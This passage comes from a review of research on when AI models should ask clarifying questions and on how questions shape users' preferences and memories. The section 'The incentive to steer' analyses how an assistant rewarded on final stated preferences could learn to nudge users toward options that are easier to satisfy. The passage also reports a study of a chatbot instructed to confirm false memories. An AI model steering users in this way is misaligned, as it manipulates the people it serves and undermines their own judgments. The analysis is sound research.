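4. For each question and each hypothesis, it writes the reply that such a user would probably give, then weights the hypotheses again in the light of that reply.
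5. It drafts an answer using the new weights and rates how well that answer would serve each hypothesis.
6. The program asks the best question if its average score, after costs, is higher than the score for answering now.

If the assistant names Edmund Gwenn, the actor in the 1947 film, without asking which version the user meant, its expected score is 0.6. If it asks first, it can always name the right actor and score 1, so asking raises the expected score by 0.4, before subtracting any penalty for asking. But if the assistant could instead list all three actors and score 0.9 whichever version the user meant, asking would add only 0.1.

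This is the same calculation as in the trip example, except that a language model supplies the numbers. The model could in principle give the probability of the user's exact words under each hypothesis, as Bayes' rule requires. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use ratings instead because those probabilities often change with irrelevant features such as typos and the length of the text. To set the costs, users say how many words they are willing to read and write per message. Messages within the limit have a cost of zero, and the cost rises steadily to 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the limit.

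### How much the calculation helps

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a benchmark in which an agent carries out cooking tasks in a simulated home. A typical request is to make an omelet for breakfast. The user is simulated by a language model that answers based on hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the percentage of these preferences that the result satisfies.

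| Method | Satisfied, familiar users | Satisfied, new users | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Prompt the model to reason before each step | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Train the model to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.2–22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
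| Tell the agent every preference | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR with examples did much better than the trained questioner and asked about a fifth as many questions. The examples were the familiar users' preferences, so REVOIR already had the preferences of any familiar user it served. The 56.0% for new users therefore better indicates how it would do with someone whose preferences it hasn't seen. Without examples, REVOIR did about as well as the agent that always asked, and it asked two questions instead of 22. Even an agent that knew every preference satisfied only about two-thirds of them, so some of the failures came from how the agents cooked rather than from not knowing the preferences.

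The decision rule doesn't explain all of this success. One variant used the same rule for choosing questions, but each of its hypotheses was a complete set of preferences. Without examples, it satisfied only 33–36%, no better than the prompted model. Results rose to 49–52% when REVOIR kept a separate probability for each preference. The variant probably did worse because it had only six hypotheses, far too few to cover the ways preferences can combine, so there might be none that matched what the user wanted.

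A second benchmark, CondAmbigQA, contains ambiguous factual questions like the one about Santa. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used it to compare REVOIR with a version that differed only in choosing questions by expected information gain. They ran both on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Answering without asking questions scored 0.495, and a model that paraphrased the reference answer scored 0.619.

With the tightest word limits, each version asked roughly two questions, and REVOIR scored 0.537 while the information-gain version scored 0.526. With the loosest limits, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions and scored 0.553, while the information-gain version asked 9.1 and scored 0.536. The information-gain version kept asking because an answer could still reduce its uncertainty about the user's meaning, whether or not that would improve the reply.

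REVOIR didn't always give the best answers. The same small model scored 0.541 with a simple prompt and 3.8 questions, using a quarter as much text as REVOIR did at the setting that used the least. Picking the best of twenty sampled attempts scored 0.564, higher than REVOIR at any setting, but took more than three times as much text as REVOIR did at the setting that used the most. REVOIR did best once the penalty for each question to the user exceeded 0.008 points, so its main benefit on this benchmark was to save the user effort.

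### When the user can correct a mistake

An assistant that can expect a correction has less reason to ask. REVOIR estimates the value of acting first as

$$V_{\text{act}} \approx R_{\text{now}} + (1 - w_{\max})(R_{\text{later}} - c)$$

Here $R_{\text{now}}$ is the expected score of the current answer, $w_{\max}$ is the weight of the leading hypothesis, $R_{\text{later}}$ is the expected score after a correction, and $c$ is the penalty for the correction. REVOIR uses $1 - w_{\max}$ as a rough estimate of the probability that the user will need to correct the answer.

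In the Santa example, naming Gwenn has a value of $0.6 + 0.4(1 - c) = 1 - 0.4c$. If answering a question is as much trouble for the user as making a correction, asking first has a value of $1 - c$. Naming Gwenn without asking is better, because every user would have to answer the question but only 40% would have to make a correction. This assumes that a wrong answer does no harm in itself. If it does an extra harm $h$, asking first is better when $h$ is more than 1.5 times $c$.

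REVOIR did adapt in this way. With the loosest word limits, allowing corrections cut its questions from 5.6 to 2.6. Users made 1.3 corrections on average, so questions and corrections together came to 3.9, and the answers got slightly better. With the tightest limits, the total rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2. For the information-gain version, allowing corrections increased the number of exchanges needed from 9.1 to 10.2.

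These results depend on users noticing mistakes. The simulator checked each answer against the intended meaning and corrected any that didn't match. Real people are less reliable, and many participants in Zheng and colleagues' study accepted faulty recommendations. If only half of users would notice that Gwenn is the wrong actor, the value of acting first falls to $0.8 - 0.2c$, and asking is better whenever $c < 0.25$. An assistant that relies on corrections should therefore estimate both its chance of making an error and the user's chance of noticing it.

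### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, with a prompt that let it either ask or answer. At every level above "low", it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. They saw similar trends in other reasoning models, and they suggest that the models use the extra effort to compose a better answer rather than to decide whether to ask.

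When one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answered directly with some reasoning, it outscored every method that asked questions. Its reply about Santa named five actors from five versions, whereas GPT-5.4-mini named only Gwenn. The scoring didn't penalize length, so a list that included the right answer did well. Such a list often works well for a factual question with a few short answers, but it doesn't help when the assistant has to choose one option, such as which ticket to buy.

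### Stakes and the price of a question

Many assistants follow a simpler rule than REVOIR's and ask questions until the model's confidence passes a threshold. But 90% confidence may be enough for guessing an animal in a game and too little for diagnosing a disease. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models both tasks in *Value of Information*. A correct animal earned 1 point, a correct diagnosis earned 10, and each question carried the same small penalty. Their program estimated a probability for each possibility on a known list, simulated the replies to closed questions, and asked the best question only if its estimated value exceeded the penalty. In the diagnosis task, it kept asking for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it.

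Across these games, a flight-choice task and an online shop, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The comparison was demanding, because the researchers picked the best settings for the alternatives by trying many of them, while their own method had no threshold to tune. They also varied the cost of a question in the combined animal and diagnosis task, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

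| Cost per question | Score with value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

At the highest cost per question, the method did worse than the best alternative, which was to ask nothing. With accurate probabilities, it couldn't do worse than that on average, because it would ask only when the expected improvement exceeded the cost. The loss suggests that the model overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases. Overestimating the value of answers does little harm when the cost per question is low, but can make the whole conversation a net loss when it is high.

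### Using disagreement to find the missing detail

The one-step simulation of answers in this method follows *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025), which chooses questions by information gain. The model considers possible solutions to the task and looks for a question whose answer would distinguish between them. This worked better than having the model reason only about which question to ask.

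Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, look for ambiguity by giving the same request to five language models and grouping the answers by meaning. They take an entropy above 0.45 across these groups as a sign that the request needs clarifying. The entropy is 0 if all five answers agree and 0.50 (using natural logarithms) if four agree and one differs, so a single differing answer is enough. They then generate three candidate questions, simulate a reply to each, collect five new answers, and choose the question that reduces the disagreement most.

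Models can disagree because a question is hard, even when its meaning is clear. They can also agree on a generic suggestion, such as a popular coffee shop, without any information about what the user likes. Yang and colleagues therefore have another model judge whether the request lacks essential information, and a further model settle any conflict. This process is too slow to run on every request, so they use it to produce about 10,000 training examples for a single small model, which decides in one step.

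On three benchmarks, a model trained on questions chosen by information gain asked about the right missing detail in 55%, 72% and 62% of cases, compared with 43%, 51% and 45% without that selection step. Deciding whether to ask remained difficult. After further training, the final model decided correctly 82% and 87% of the time on two of the benchmarks, but only 65% of the time on the third, which covers a broad range of topics.

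Neither information gain nor the value of information works well when there is no specific decision to make. A recruiter might gain one bit by asking whether a candidate is willing to relocate, and also one bit by asking whether they prefer coffee to tea, so information gain doesn't separate the two questions. The value of each answer is hard to calculate if nobody has decided which job is on offer. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, studied how models prioritize information in such cases. They gave 11 models the same arguments about controversial topics and measured how strongly each model favored pursuing an argument for a given purpose. The correlations between models mostly ranged from 0.2 to 0.6.

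These differences add up over an interview. De Lima and Yang had each model choose 100 views in a row to ask a simulated respondent about, under identical rules. One model covered an average of 23 topics and another covered 45. Several of the larger models avoided repetition, but only if the prompt told them that repeated information was worth less. With a neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-14B gave almost as much priority to pursuing a view it had already confirmed as it would have without any record of the interview. When developers choose a language model to judge the value of questions, they are therefore also choosing what the assistant will tend to ask about, and they should tell it explicitly that repetition wastes the user's time.

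### Training models to ask

Models may guess partly because of how developers train them. People who rate a model's responses usually see only its next message, so a complete answer looks more helpful than a question, even if the answer assumes the wrong meaning. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, rate each message by what happens later in the conversation.

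They start with a question that has several accepted answers and create one simulated user for each. If the model asks for clarification, every simulated user replies, and the model then answers each of them. The score is the fraction of users who get the answer they wanted. For the Santa question, "Edmund Gwenn" would satisfy one user in three, while "Which version do you mean?" could lead to the right answer for all three. If a direct answer and a question score the same, the direct answer is preferred, so the model learns not to ask unnecessary questions.

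Across three base models, this training improved the match with the accepted answers by 4–5% compared with training that rated only the next message. It also improved decisions about whether to ask by 3%. Zhang and colleagues trained with one simulator and tested with another, GPT-4, to make sure the model hadn't just adapted to the first one's quirks.

Pranav M R and colleagues trained their model for longer conversations, in which it questioned a simulated user about details missing from an image request. It then wrote a full description of the image and was rewarded for the share of the missing details it included. The model held 32 conversations for each request, and training reinforced its behavior in those that scored above average. A detail that anyone could guess from the request raised all 32 scores alike, so the model gained nothing by guessing it. When the researchers didn't let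 the trained model ask anything, it recovered 13.6% of the missing details, no better than before training, so the improvement came from the questions.

They then ran 456 sessions with 76 people, who each did six rounds split between the trained and untrained versions. In each round, the participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to fifteen. The assistant then produced a single image.

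| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the dialogue | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity of the description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity of the image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The gains are improvements over what the participant's first request would have produced, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Training roughly doubled them, a statistically significant difference, but they are small, and the study doesn't establish whether participants were happier with their images. The versions didn't differ significantly for participants who answered at most one question, which again suggests that the benefit came from the conversation.

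The trained version asked fewer questions partly because each one covered more. Its questions were about 21 words longer and the replies about 17 words longer, and it seems to have asked fewer yes-no questions. Participants read and wrote more text but finished 18% sooner. A method that applies the same penalty to every question, like that of Dong and colleagues, would not account for this difference in effort.

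Training was less successful at teaching the models when to stop asking. In the simulations, when the trained models could decide how many questions to ask, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the hidden details. The human study didn't test this ability because the participants decided when to stop. REVOIR has an explicit rule for stopping, and a trained model could supply it with better candidate questions.

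The reward also counted every hidden detail equally, although some matter far more to a user than others. Weighting the details by importance barely changed the results, but a language model assigned the weights without information about what a particular user wanted the picture for.

### Who loses when the assistant guesses

An assistant that doesn't ask about a user's unstated preferences has to assume they match what most people want. This serves most people well but everyone else badly. Park, Donahue and Raghavan's *When to Ask a Question* models the problem with two groups of users who have opposite tastes. For example, one group of tourists might prefer museums and historical sites while the other prefers restaurants and cafes, though individuals sometimes differ from their group. The assistant can't ask which group someone belongs to, but it can ask about single preferences and infer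 the rest.

Suppose there are ten yes-no preferences and 80% of users belong to the majority group. Each of a user's preferences differs from their group's pattern with probability 0.1. A user's utility starts at 10 and falls by 1 for each wrong guess and each question.

1. If the assistant asks nothing, it follows the majority pattern throughout. Majority users expect 1 wrong guess and minority users expect 9.
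2. If it asks about one preference, it should fill in the other nine to match the group that the reply points to. With probability 0.9 the reply points to the right group, and the assistant makes 0.9 wrong guesses on average. With probability 0.1 it points to the wrong one, and the average is 8.1.
3. After one question, both groups therefore expect 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 8.1 = 1.62 wrong guesses.

| | Majority user | Minority user | Average over all users |
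|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 9 | 1 | 7.40 |
| One question | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |

Average utility is slightly higher without the question, and asking more than one question lowers it further. An assistant that maximizes expected utility will therefore not ask, and a fifth of its users will get almost nothing they want. Asking one question would raise utility by 6.38 for each of those users and lower it by 1.62 for each user in the majority.

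Park and colleagues conclude that a designer who cares about inequality should have the assistant ask more. This would also make its output more varied, because the assistant's guesses vary least on points that users leave unstated. REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues both average over what users probably want, so they can also favor the majority at the minority's expense. Zhang and colleagues' scoring is less prone to this because it creates one simulated user for each accepted answer, so a rare interpretation counts as much as a common one.

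### Simulated users and real ones

Almost all the evidence that these methods work comes from simulations.

| Study | Source of the replies | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | Language model | Nine people judged finished conversations |
| Dong and colleagues | Automated benchmarks | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Language model | None in the conversations |
| Yang and colleagues | Language model | Experts and other users compared pairs of responses |
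| De Lima and Yang | Random confirmation or non-confirmation | None |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | Language model in training, people in the final test | 76 people wrote requests and answered questions |

The judges in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' study read conversations and said whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulator in 72 of 89 cases. People would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulator rejected, which accounts for most of the disagreement. Real users might therefore make fewer corrections than the experiments assume, sometimes because they would be content with an answer that doesn't match what they originally meant.

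The researchers also made the simulator inattentive, so that a fifth of its replies were remarks like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still compared well with the alternatives, although it was given no information that users might behave this way. This is a useful test of robustness, but random inattention is only one way people differ from simulators. People also misread questions, say what they think the assistant wants to hear, and lose interest when the questions seem pointless.

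The human study by Pranav M R and colleagues shows how a simulator can mislead in this respect. Their impatient simulated user stopped answering at a random point, regardless of what the assistant had asked. Training with this user brought no clear advantage, even in tests with equally impatient simulated users. Real participants stopped sooner with the better questioner, and the researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough. If so, patience depends on the questions, and a model trained with a simulator that stops at random can't learn how to keep someone's attention.

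Tests of whether a model recognizes an ambiguous request are even further from real use. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of systems that take the initiative, argue that accuracy on such tests doesn't by itself predict whether users will benefit. They treat staying silent, asking, offering help and acting as alternatives in a single decision, so a question has to be better than both saying nothing and guessing. They also keep a record of what the user has permitted, separate from the system's beliefs about what the user wants. An assistant that is 99% sure a user would approve a purchase still doesn't have the user's approval, and a method that asks only to resolve uncertainty might not ask for it.

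Even the participants who answered questions in person based their answers on a photograph they had to match, rather than on their own preferences. They could look at the photograph throughout, so the right answer to "What color is the car?" existed before the assistant asked. Someone planning a holiday or furnishing a room may have no such picture, and may settle on an answer only because they were asked.

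## How questions shape the preferences they ask about

The methods for valuing a question assume that asking it reveals a preference without changing it. But when people have no settled preference, the way an assistant asks can influence what they say they want. Questions can also change what people remember.

### Different ways of asking, different preferences

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews two decades of experiments in which equivalent ways of asking people what they prefer gave different results. If people simply reported what they already wanted, the results would agree, just as the heavier of two objects is the same whether we put them on opposite sides of a balance or weigh them one at a time.

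Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of gambles with similar average payoffs, such as these:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

The students said which gamble in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the safer gamble about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they then put a higher price on the riskier one. Almost three-quarters of the students did this every time they had chosen the safer gamble.

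Students rated the preferences they later reversed as just as strong as the ones they kept, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a gamble by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward, which favors the gamble with the big prize. People have no such starting point when they choose between two gambles.

These students were only imagining the bets. In a smaller experiment, 14 students played for real money. When they chose the safer gamble, they still priced the riskier one higher 56% of the time. One student in a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic had chosen the safer gamble three times but priced it at 400 points and the riskier one at 500 to 650. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said yes.

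Slovic recounts that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding of preference reversals as applied to economics. They controlled for 13 possible explanations, including that psychologists had run the earlier experiments, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them in experimental markets where participants repeated the task, received feedback and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency. People who use an assistant to choose an apartment or a medical treatment rarely get that kind of practice.

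Similar reversals occur without gambles. In one study, 67% of people chose a road safety program that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same programs with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by these values, only 4% would have chosen the program that saved more lives. In another study, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer.

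These experiments show that answers depend on the method of asking, but not that a question permanently changes what someone wants. A defender of fixed preferences could say that one of the methods is biased, and Slovic describes some evidence for this. In nearly two-thirds of the reversals in one experiment, people set a high price on the riskier gamble but then chose a smaller sum of cash over it. If choices were accurate and prices were not, an assistant could correct for the bias by estimating how people with each preference answer each type of question.

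That correction works only if the person already has a preference to recover. Slovic thinks people often construct their preferences on the spot when a decision is important, complex or unfamiliar. *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation* (Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about attitudes to risk. Someone who takes the same train every week presumably doesn't construct a preference each time, so the problem is most serious for the decisions people most need help with.

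Some surveys ask people what they would pay to protect the environment. Slovic and two colleagues advised the designers of these surveys to work as "architects" who help people build a defensible view, not as "archaeologists" who uncover one. The philosopher Douglas MacLean raised a related concern about medicine. He said that if a doctor's questions help construct a patient's preferences, the doctor should do this consciously and without dominating the patient.

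### Questions that change memories

Users often describe their preferences from memory, and questions can change memories too. Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, showed 150 students a video of a car accident with no barn in it. She asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn", and asked the others the same question without mentioning a barn. A week later, 17.3% of the students whose question had mentioned the barn said they had seen one, compared with 2.7% of the others.

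The question about the barn falsely presupposed that there was one. To find out whether simply mentioning an object has the same effect, Loftus asked another group directly about things that weren't in a film, such as "Did you see a school bus?" A week later, this group reported seeing 15.6% of those things, compared with 29.2% for people whose questions had presupposed them and 8.4% for people who had heard nothing about them.

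Loftus also describes an unpublished study that asked people about their own lives. When interviewers asked 40 people whether they got headaches "frequently, and, if so, how often", the average answer was 2.2 a week. When the question said "occasionally" instead, the average was 0.7. People also reported having tried more headache products when the suggested numbers were 1, 5 and 10 than when they were 1, 2 and 3. The study measured immediate answers, so the wording may have affected only what people reported. But an assistant that asks whether a user travels once, five times or ten times a year could get a similarly distorted answer.

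People are more careful with a question when they have a reason to distrust its source. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory*, showed 106 students slides of a car accident and then gave some of them questions that presupposed four things the slides didn't show. Two days later, these students reported an average of 0.94 of the four items, compared with 0.43 for students who had received neutral questions. When the instructions attributed the same misleading questions to a lawyer for the driver who caused the accident, the average was 0.54, which wasn't significantly different from the neutral group's. A user who regards an assistant as neutral may therefore be easier to mislead than one who knows it earns a commission.

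In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) compared chatbots with a written survey. They showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Three of the four groups then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One question asked about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The table shows the share of the five false details that people in each group later reported.

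| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the memory test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that generated replies | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The difference between the survey and the scripted chatbot was small enough to be due to chance. The other chatbot misled people more, but its designers had also instructed it to confirm answers that matched the false details, and it often elaborated on them. If someone agreed about the camera, it praised their attention to detail and explained how useful the footage would be. So the 36.4% measures the combined effect of misleading questions and false confirmation in a system designed to mislead.

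None of these memory experiments measured what people wanted. If an assistant asks "What did you like about the pool at your last hotel?" and there was no pool, some users might later remember one, but the experiments don't show whether those users would then want a pool at their next hotel.

### The incentive to steer

Suppose developers reward an assistant for satisfying the preferences that users state at the end of a conversation. If the assistant's questions can influence those preferences, it can earn more reward either by finding a more suitable option or by asking questions that lead users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy.

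Let $T_Q(s' \mid s)$ be the probability that a user who starts in preference state $s$ ends up in state $s'$ after the question $Q$. If users report their final preferences truthfully, the assistant's expected reward is

$$R(Q) = \sum_s P(s) \sum_{s'} T_Q(s' \mid s)\,\max_a U(a,s')$$

The usual value-of-information calculation assumes that $s'$ always equals $s$. Without that assumption, the assistant can increase its reward by moving people into states where one of the available actions scores well.

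In the trip example, suppose that the plane is full. Users who care most about speed can then get at most 6, from the train. If the assistant asks a neutral question and books the best remaining option for everyone, the expected utility is

$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 5 = 8.3$$

Now suppose the assistant asks, "Everything left takes a few hours, so would you rather save money?" A fraction $f$ of the users who cared about speed decide that price matters most, and nobody else changes their mind. The assistant books the bus for those who did and scores 10 for each of them. Its expected reward rises to $8.3 + 1.2f$, but expected utility under the users' original preferences falls to $8.3 - 1.8f$, because the bus was worth nothing to someone in a hurry. If half of the users who cared about speed change their minds, the expected reward is 8.9 and the expected utility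 under the original preferences is 7.4.

The assistant needs no plan to manipulate anyone. Training that reinforces whatever questions came before a high score would favor this one.

Judging the assistant by users' original preferences would remove the incentive, but it would also penalize some good questions. A user who had never thought about emissions might decide when asked that they matter more than saving a few euros, and be glad of the question. In theory, assistance games avoid the problem by scoring the assistant on the person's actual reward function, regardless of what the person says, but this works only if that function stays fixed.

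The experiments show that questions can influence people, but they don't show that assistants learn to use questions this way. The chatbot in Chan and colleagues' study misled people because of its instructions, and no reward shaped its questions.

Steering could also be hard to detect. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, points out that people can debate a warning label on sugary drinks because they all see it. If an AI system gives everyone different prompts, they have no shared experience to discuss. Koralus also argues that people discover their values partly by making decisions, so systems that help with many decisions could gradually influence the criteria people use, including for deciding whether to use such systems.

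### Letting users see what the assistant has in mind

Genot and Jacot argue that a question can be informative before anyone answers it, which suggests a more helpful use of this influence. If an assistant asks "Would you like a window seat on the train?", the user learns that it plans to book the train and can object before it does. But a user who is unsure about taking the train might treat the question as a recommendation.

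*Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) gives an example of an assistant that shows its reasoning as it asks. It tells a user that, given their budget and their tastes in landscape and weather, it can offer a beach resort in Dubai or one in Miami. The user prefers Miami and, when asked why, replies that Amnesty International has reported unethical labor practices in Dubai. By listing what it has taken into account, the assistant makes it easy for the user to notice what is missing. The assistant can then consider labor practices when it plans later trips.

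The researchers wrote this dialogue as an illustration, so it doesn't show how real users would respond. Loftus's results give some reason to state assumptions openly rather than leave them implicit, since people reported fewer false details after direct questions than after questions that took the details for granted. An assistant could say, "I'm planning to book the train because it suits most people. Is there a reason it wouldn't suit you?" This tells the user the plan and the reason for it, and invites an objection.

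### Judgments that further questions would not overturn

Koralus offers a standard for distinguishing helpful influence from steering. He contrasts his approach with nudges, which change people's behavior without changing their options. For example, an employer might enroll everyone in a pension plan by default and let them opt out. Koralus accepts that people need some defaults because they can't consider every choice. But he fears that AI systems could extend nudges to almost every decision and direct people toward ends someone else has chosen.

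He argues that an AI system should instead help people reach what he calls erotetic equilibrium. A judgment is in erotetic equilibrium if it would stay the same whichever questions from an appropriate range the person considered. Let $R$ be that range and $J(S)$ the judgment the person would reach after considering the questions in $S$. We can then write the condition for a judgment $j$ as

$$J(S) = j \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq R$$

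People don't have to consider every question, or even any, to make a choice that further questions wouldn't change. In Koralus's example, someone who has stocked a fridge with care can eat whatever looks good, because questions about health or going shopping instead probably wouldn't change the choice. If the fridge contained mainly cake and champagne, those questions probably would change an equally quick choice. Koralus calls an environment like the well-stocked fridge an "erotetic home".

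On this view, it doesn't matter who raises the question that changes your mind. Suppose you believe that knowledge is justified true belief. A philosopher asks whether you know that it is noon if your watch has stopped but happens to show the right time. Most people say no, and may then give up the definition. Koralus thinks the new view is still their own, because they changed their minds by their own standards.

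A question can also move someone away from a stable judgment. In another of his examples, someone in a hurry opens a food delivery app and would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. The app asks, "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?" The customer worries about missing out and orders the popular dish, although popularity would not matter to them if they stopped to think. The question has this effect without adding options or saying anything false. If an assistant's success were measured by orders, it would have no reason to avoid asking it.

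Koralus bases the proposal on a theory of how people reason, set out in *The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning* (Koralus and Mascarenhas, 2013). Its central idea is that people treat new information as an answer to whatever question they have in mind, and often accept it too quickly. Suppose that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the window, or Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. We then learn that Jane is kneeling by the fire. In one experiment, about 80% of people concluded that she is looking at the window. This doesn't follow, because Mark could be standing at the window and peering into the garden while Jane kneels by the fire with her eyes closed.

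Koralus and Mascarenhas prove that people who systematically asked a certain type of question about each new premise would draw only valid conclusions. The proof covers reasoning with words like "and", "or" and "not", where logic determines which conclusions are correct. It doesn't extend to choosing between the bus and the train, where there is no independent standard for checking whether the questions led to the right choice.

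Two people can also answer the same questions differently and both reach equilibrium. Koralus welcomes this. His model is a philosophy tutor who makes sure students face the main questions about a topic but doesn't try to convert them to the tutor's view. But if one person could reach either of two stable judgments, depending on which considerations came up early, an assistant could still steer them toward the more convenient one. The standard would rule out the popular dish but might not rule out this subtler influence.

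### A prototype

Koralus relies on an "inquiry complex" to decide which questions matter. This is a structured set of questions that a community thinks anyone with a serious view on a topic should be able to face. He wants users to choose which communities' questions to adopt, and to own and control their systems. He also wants them to have strong privacy, because a record of someone's deliberations is close to a record of their thoughts.

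HAI Lab's *The Inquiry Complex* describes an early attempt at Oxford to build this. Its open-source program, Inquiry Chat, uses a graph of questions with background material for each. An AI system takes the user through the questions by text or voice, in the style of a Socratic dialogue, and tracks how close the user is to equilibrium. The release includes two graphs based on John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* and tools for making graphs from other texts.

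Neither HAI Lab, which calls the program a first proof of concept, nor Koralus's paper reports any tests with users. A test would have to measure more than whether people enjoy the conversation. Researchers could ask users for a judgment at the end, then ask them questions the program had left out and count how many change their minds. They could also vary the order of the questions to see whether that changes people's final judgments. Fully checking the definition would be impractical even for a short list of questions, because ten questions can form 1,024 different sets.

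Conversation alone may not change people's answers much. Hansen, Francis and Greening compared conversations with fixed surveys in experiments on philosophical questions in *Socratic Questionnaires*. They found no consistent quantitative effect of the format, although the conversations revealed how participants had understood or misunderstood the scenarios. Perhaps people's judgments were already fairly stable, or perhaps the conversations didn't raise the questions that would have changed their minds.

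### Reasoning together

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues have a similar aim but set more explicit rules for the conversation. They propose inquiry dialogues, in which a person and an AI system build arguments together and may attack their own arguments as well as each other's. Most formal models of argument instead describe persuasion, in which one side wins.

The rules begin with templates for common kinds of argument. One template is for arguments that an action will achieve a goal in certain circumstances and so promote a value. It has sixteen critical questions, such as whether the action would also harm another value. An argument holds unless another defeats it, and the participants' preferences partly determine which arguments succeed.

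In their longer example, a user tells a system called SocrAPP that abortion should be illegal. SocrAPP asks why, and the user appeals to the right to life. SocrAPP then asks about a woman's right to choose and, when the user doesn't see the connection, explains the conflict between the two rights. The user replies that the right to life takes precedence, and SocrAPP asks why. It could also ask whether the user supports the death penalty. A user who does would have to explain the apparent contradiction, perhaps by limiting the right to life to people who haven't taken a life.

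Both proposals let people change their values during a conversation, but their standards for the result differ. Koralus asks whether the person's judgment would survive further questions. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want a dialogue to establish a claim exactly when the claim follows from the information the participants have contributed. Their standard is easier to check because the arguments are explicit. But it depends on participants being honest and putting forward every relevant argument, and an assistant with an incentive to steer might not do so. Their paper is a research plan, so it doesn't test whether language models can follow the rules.

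### Who chooses the questions, and when do they stop?

Neither proposal removes the influence of whoever selects the questions. Koralus acknowledges that the tutor's view guides which questions the student explores. As a safeguard, he proposes a market in which people can choose which assistant and which set of questions to use. This would help people who notice that their assistant is steering them, but others might choose an assistant because its questions are comfortable.

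Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues say that SocrAPP should explore ethical views without persuading the user to adopt one. Yet when the dialogue turns to the consequences of legal abortion, the reply they wrote for it offers studies showing that a right to choose reduces poverty, and articles discussing those findings. The studies may be sound, but a user who sees only these would get a one-sided picture. Users could notice such gaps more easily if they were shown which relevant questions and evidence the assistant had left out.

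Deciding when to stop asking questions is also difficult. Koralus says that people should respond to good questions when they arise but needn't look for every possible one. For example, someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to ask whether there is better company at another table. He admits that no inquiry can settle which questions are appropriate, because that is itself open to inquiry. The assumption that participants in an inquiry dialogue put forward every relevant argument has the opposite problem, because it can lead to too many questions. Answering sixteen critical questions may be reasonable for a decision about surgery, but it is excessive for choosing a sandwich.

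There is little evidence about how much questioning people would accept for small decisions. In the image study by Pranav M R and colleagues, participants stopped after three to five questions on average. A long discussion of values before every train journey would probably annoy most users, even if it made their judgments more stable.

Koralus's fridge suggests a better approach. An assistant could discuss in detail how someone likes to travel, then book ordinary trips without asking, and return to the subject when something important changes. One skewed question in the original discussion could then affect years of bookings. This is another reason for the assistant to save its questions along with the answers, so the user can check how it arrived at their preferences.

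## Combining logical checks with value calculations

An assistant that saves its questions can show a user where a stored preference came from, but it still needs a way to write good questions. It can use the logic of questions to detect a question with no true answer, and the value of information to detect one whose answer isn't worth the user's time. The procedure below uses both, combining steps from the theories in earlier sections. It doesn't describe an existing system.

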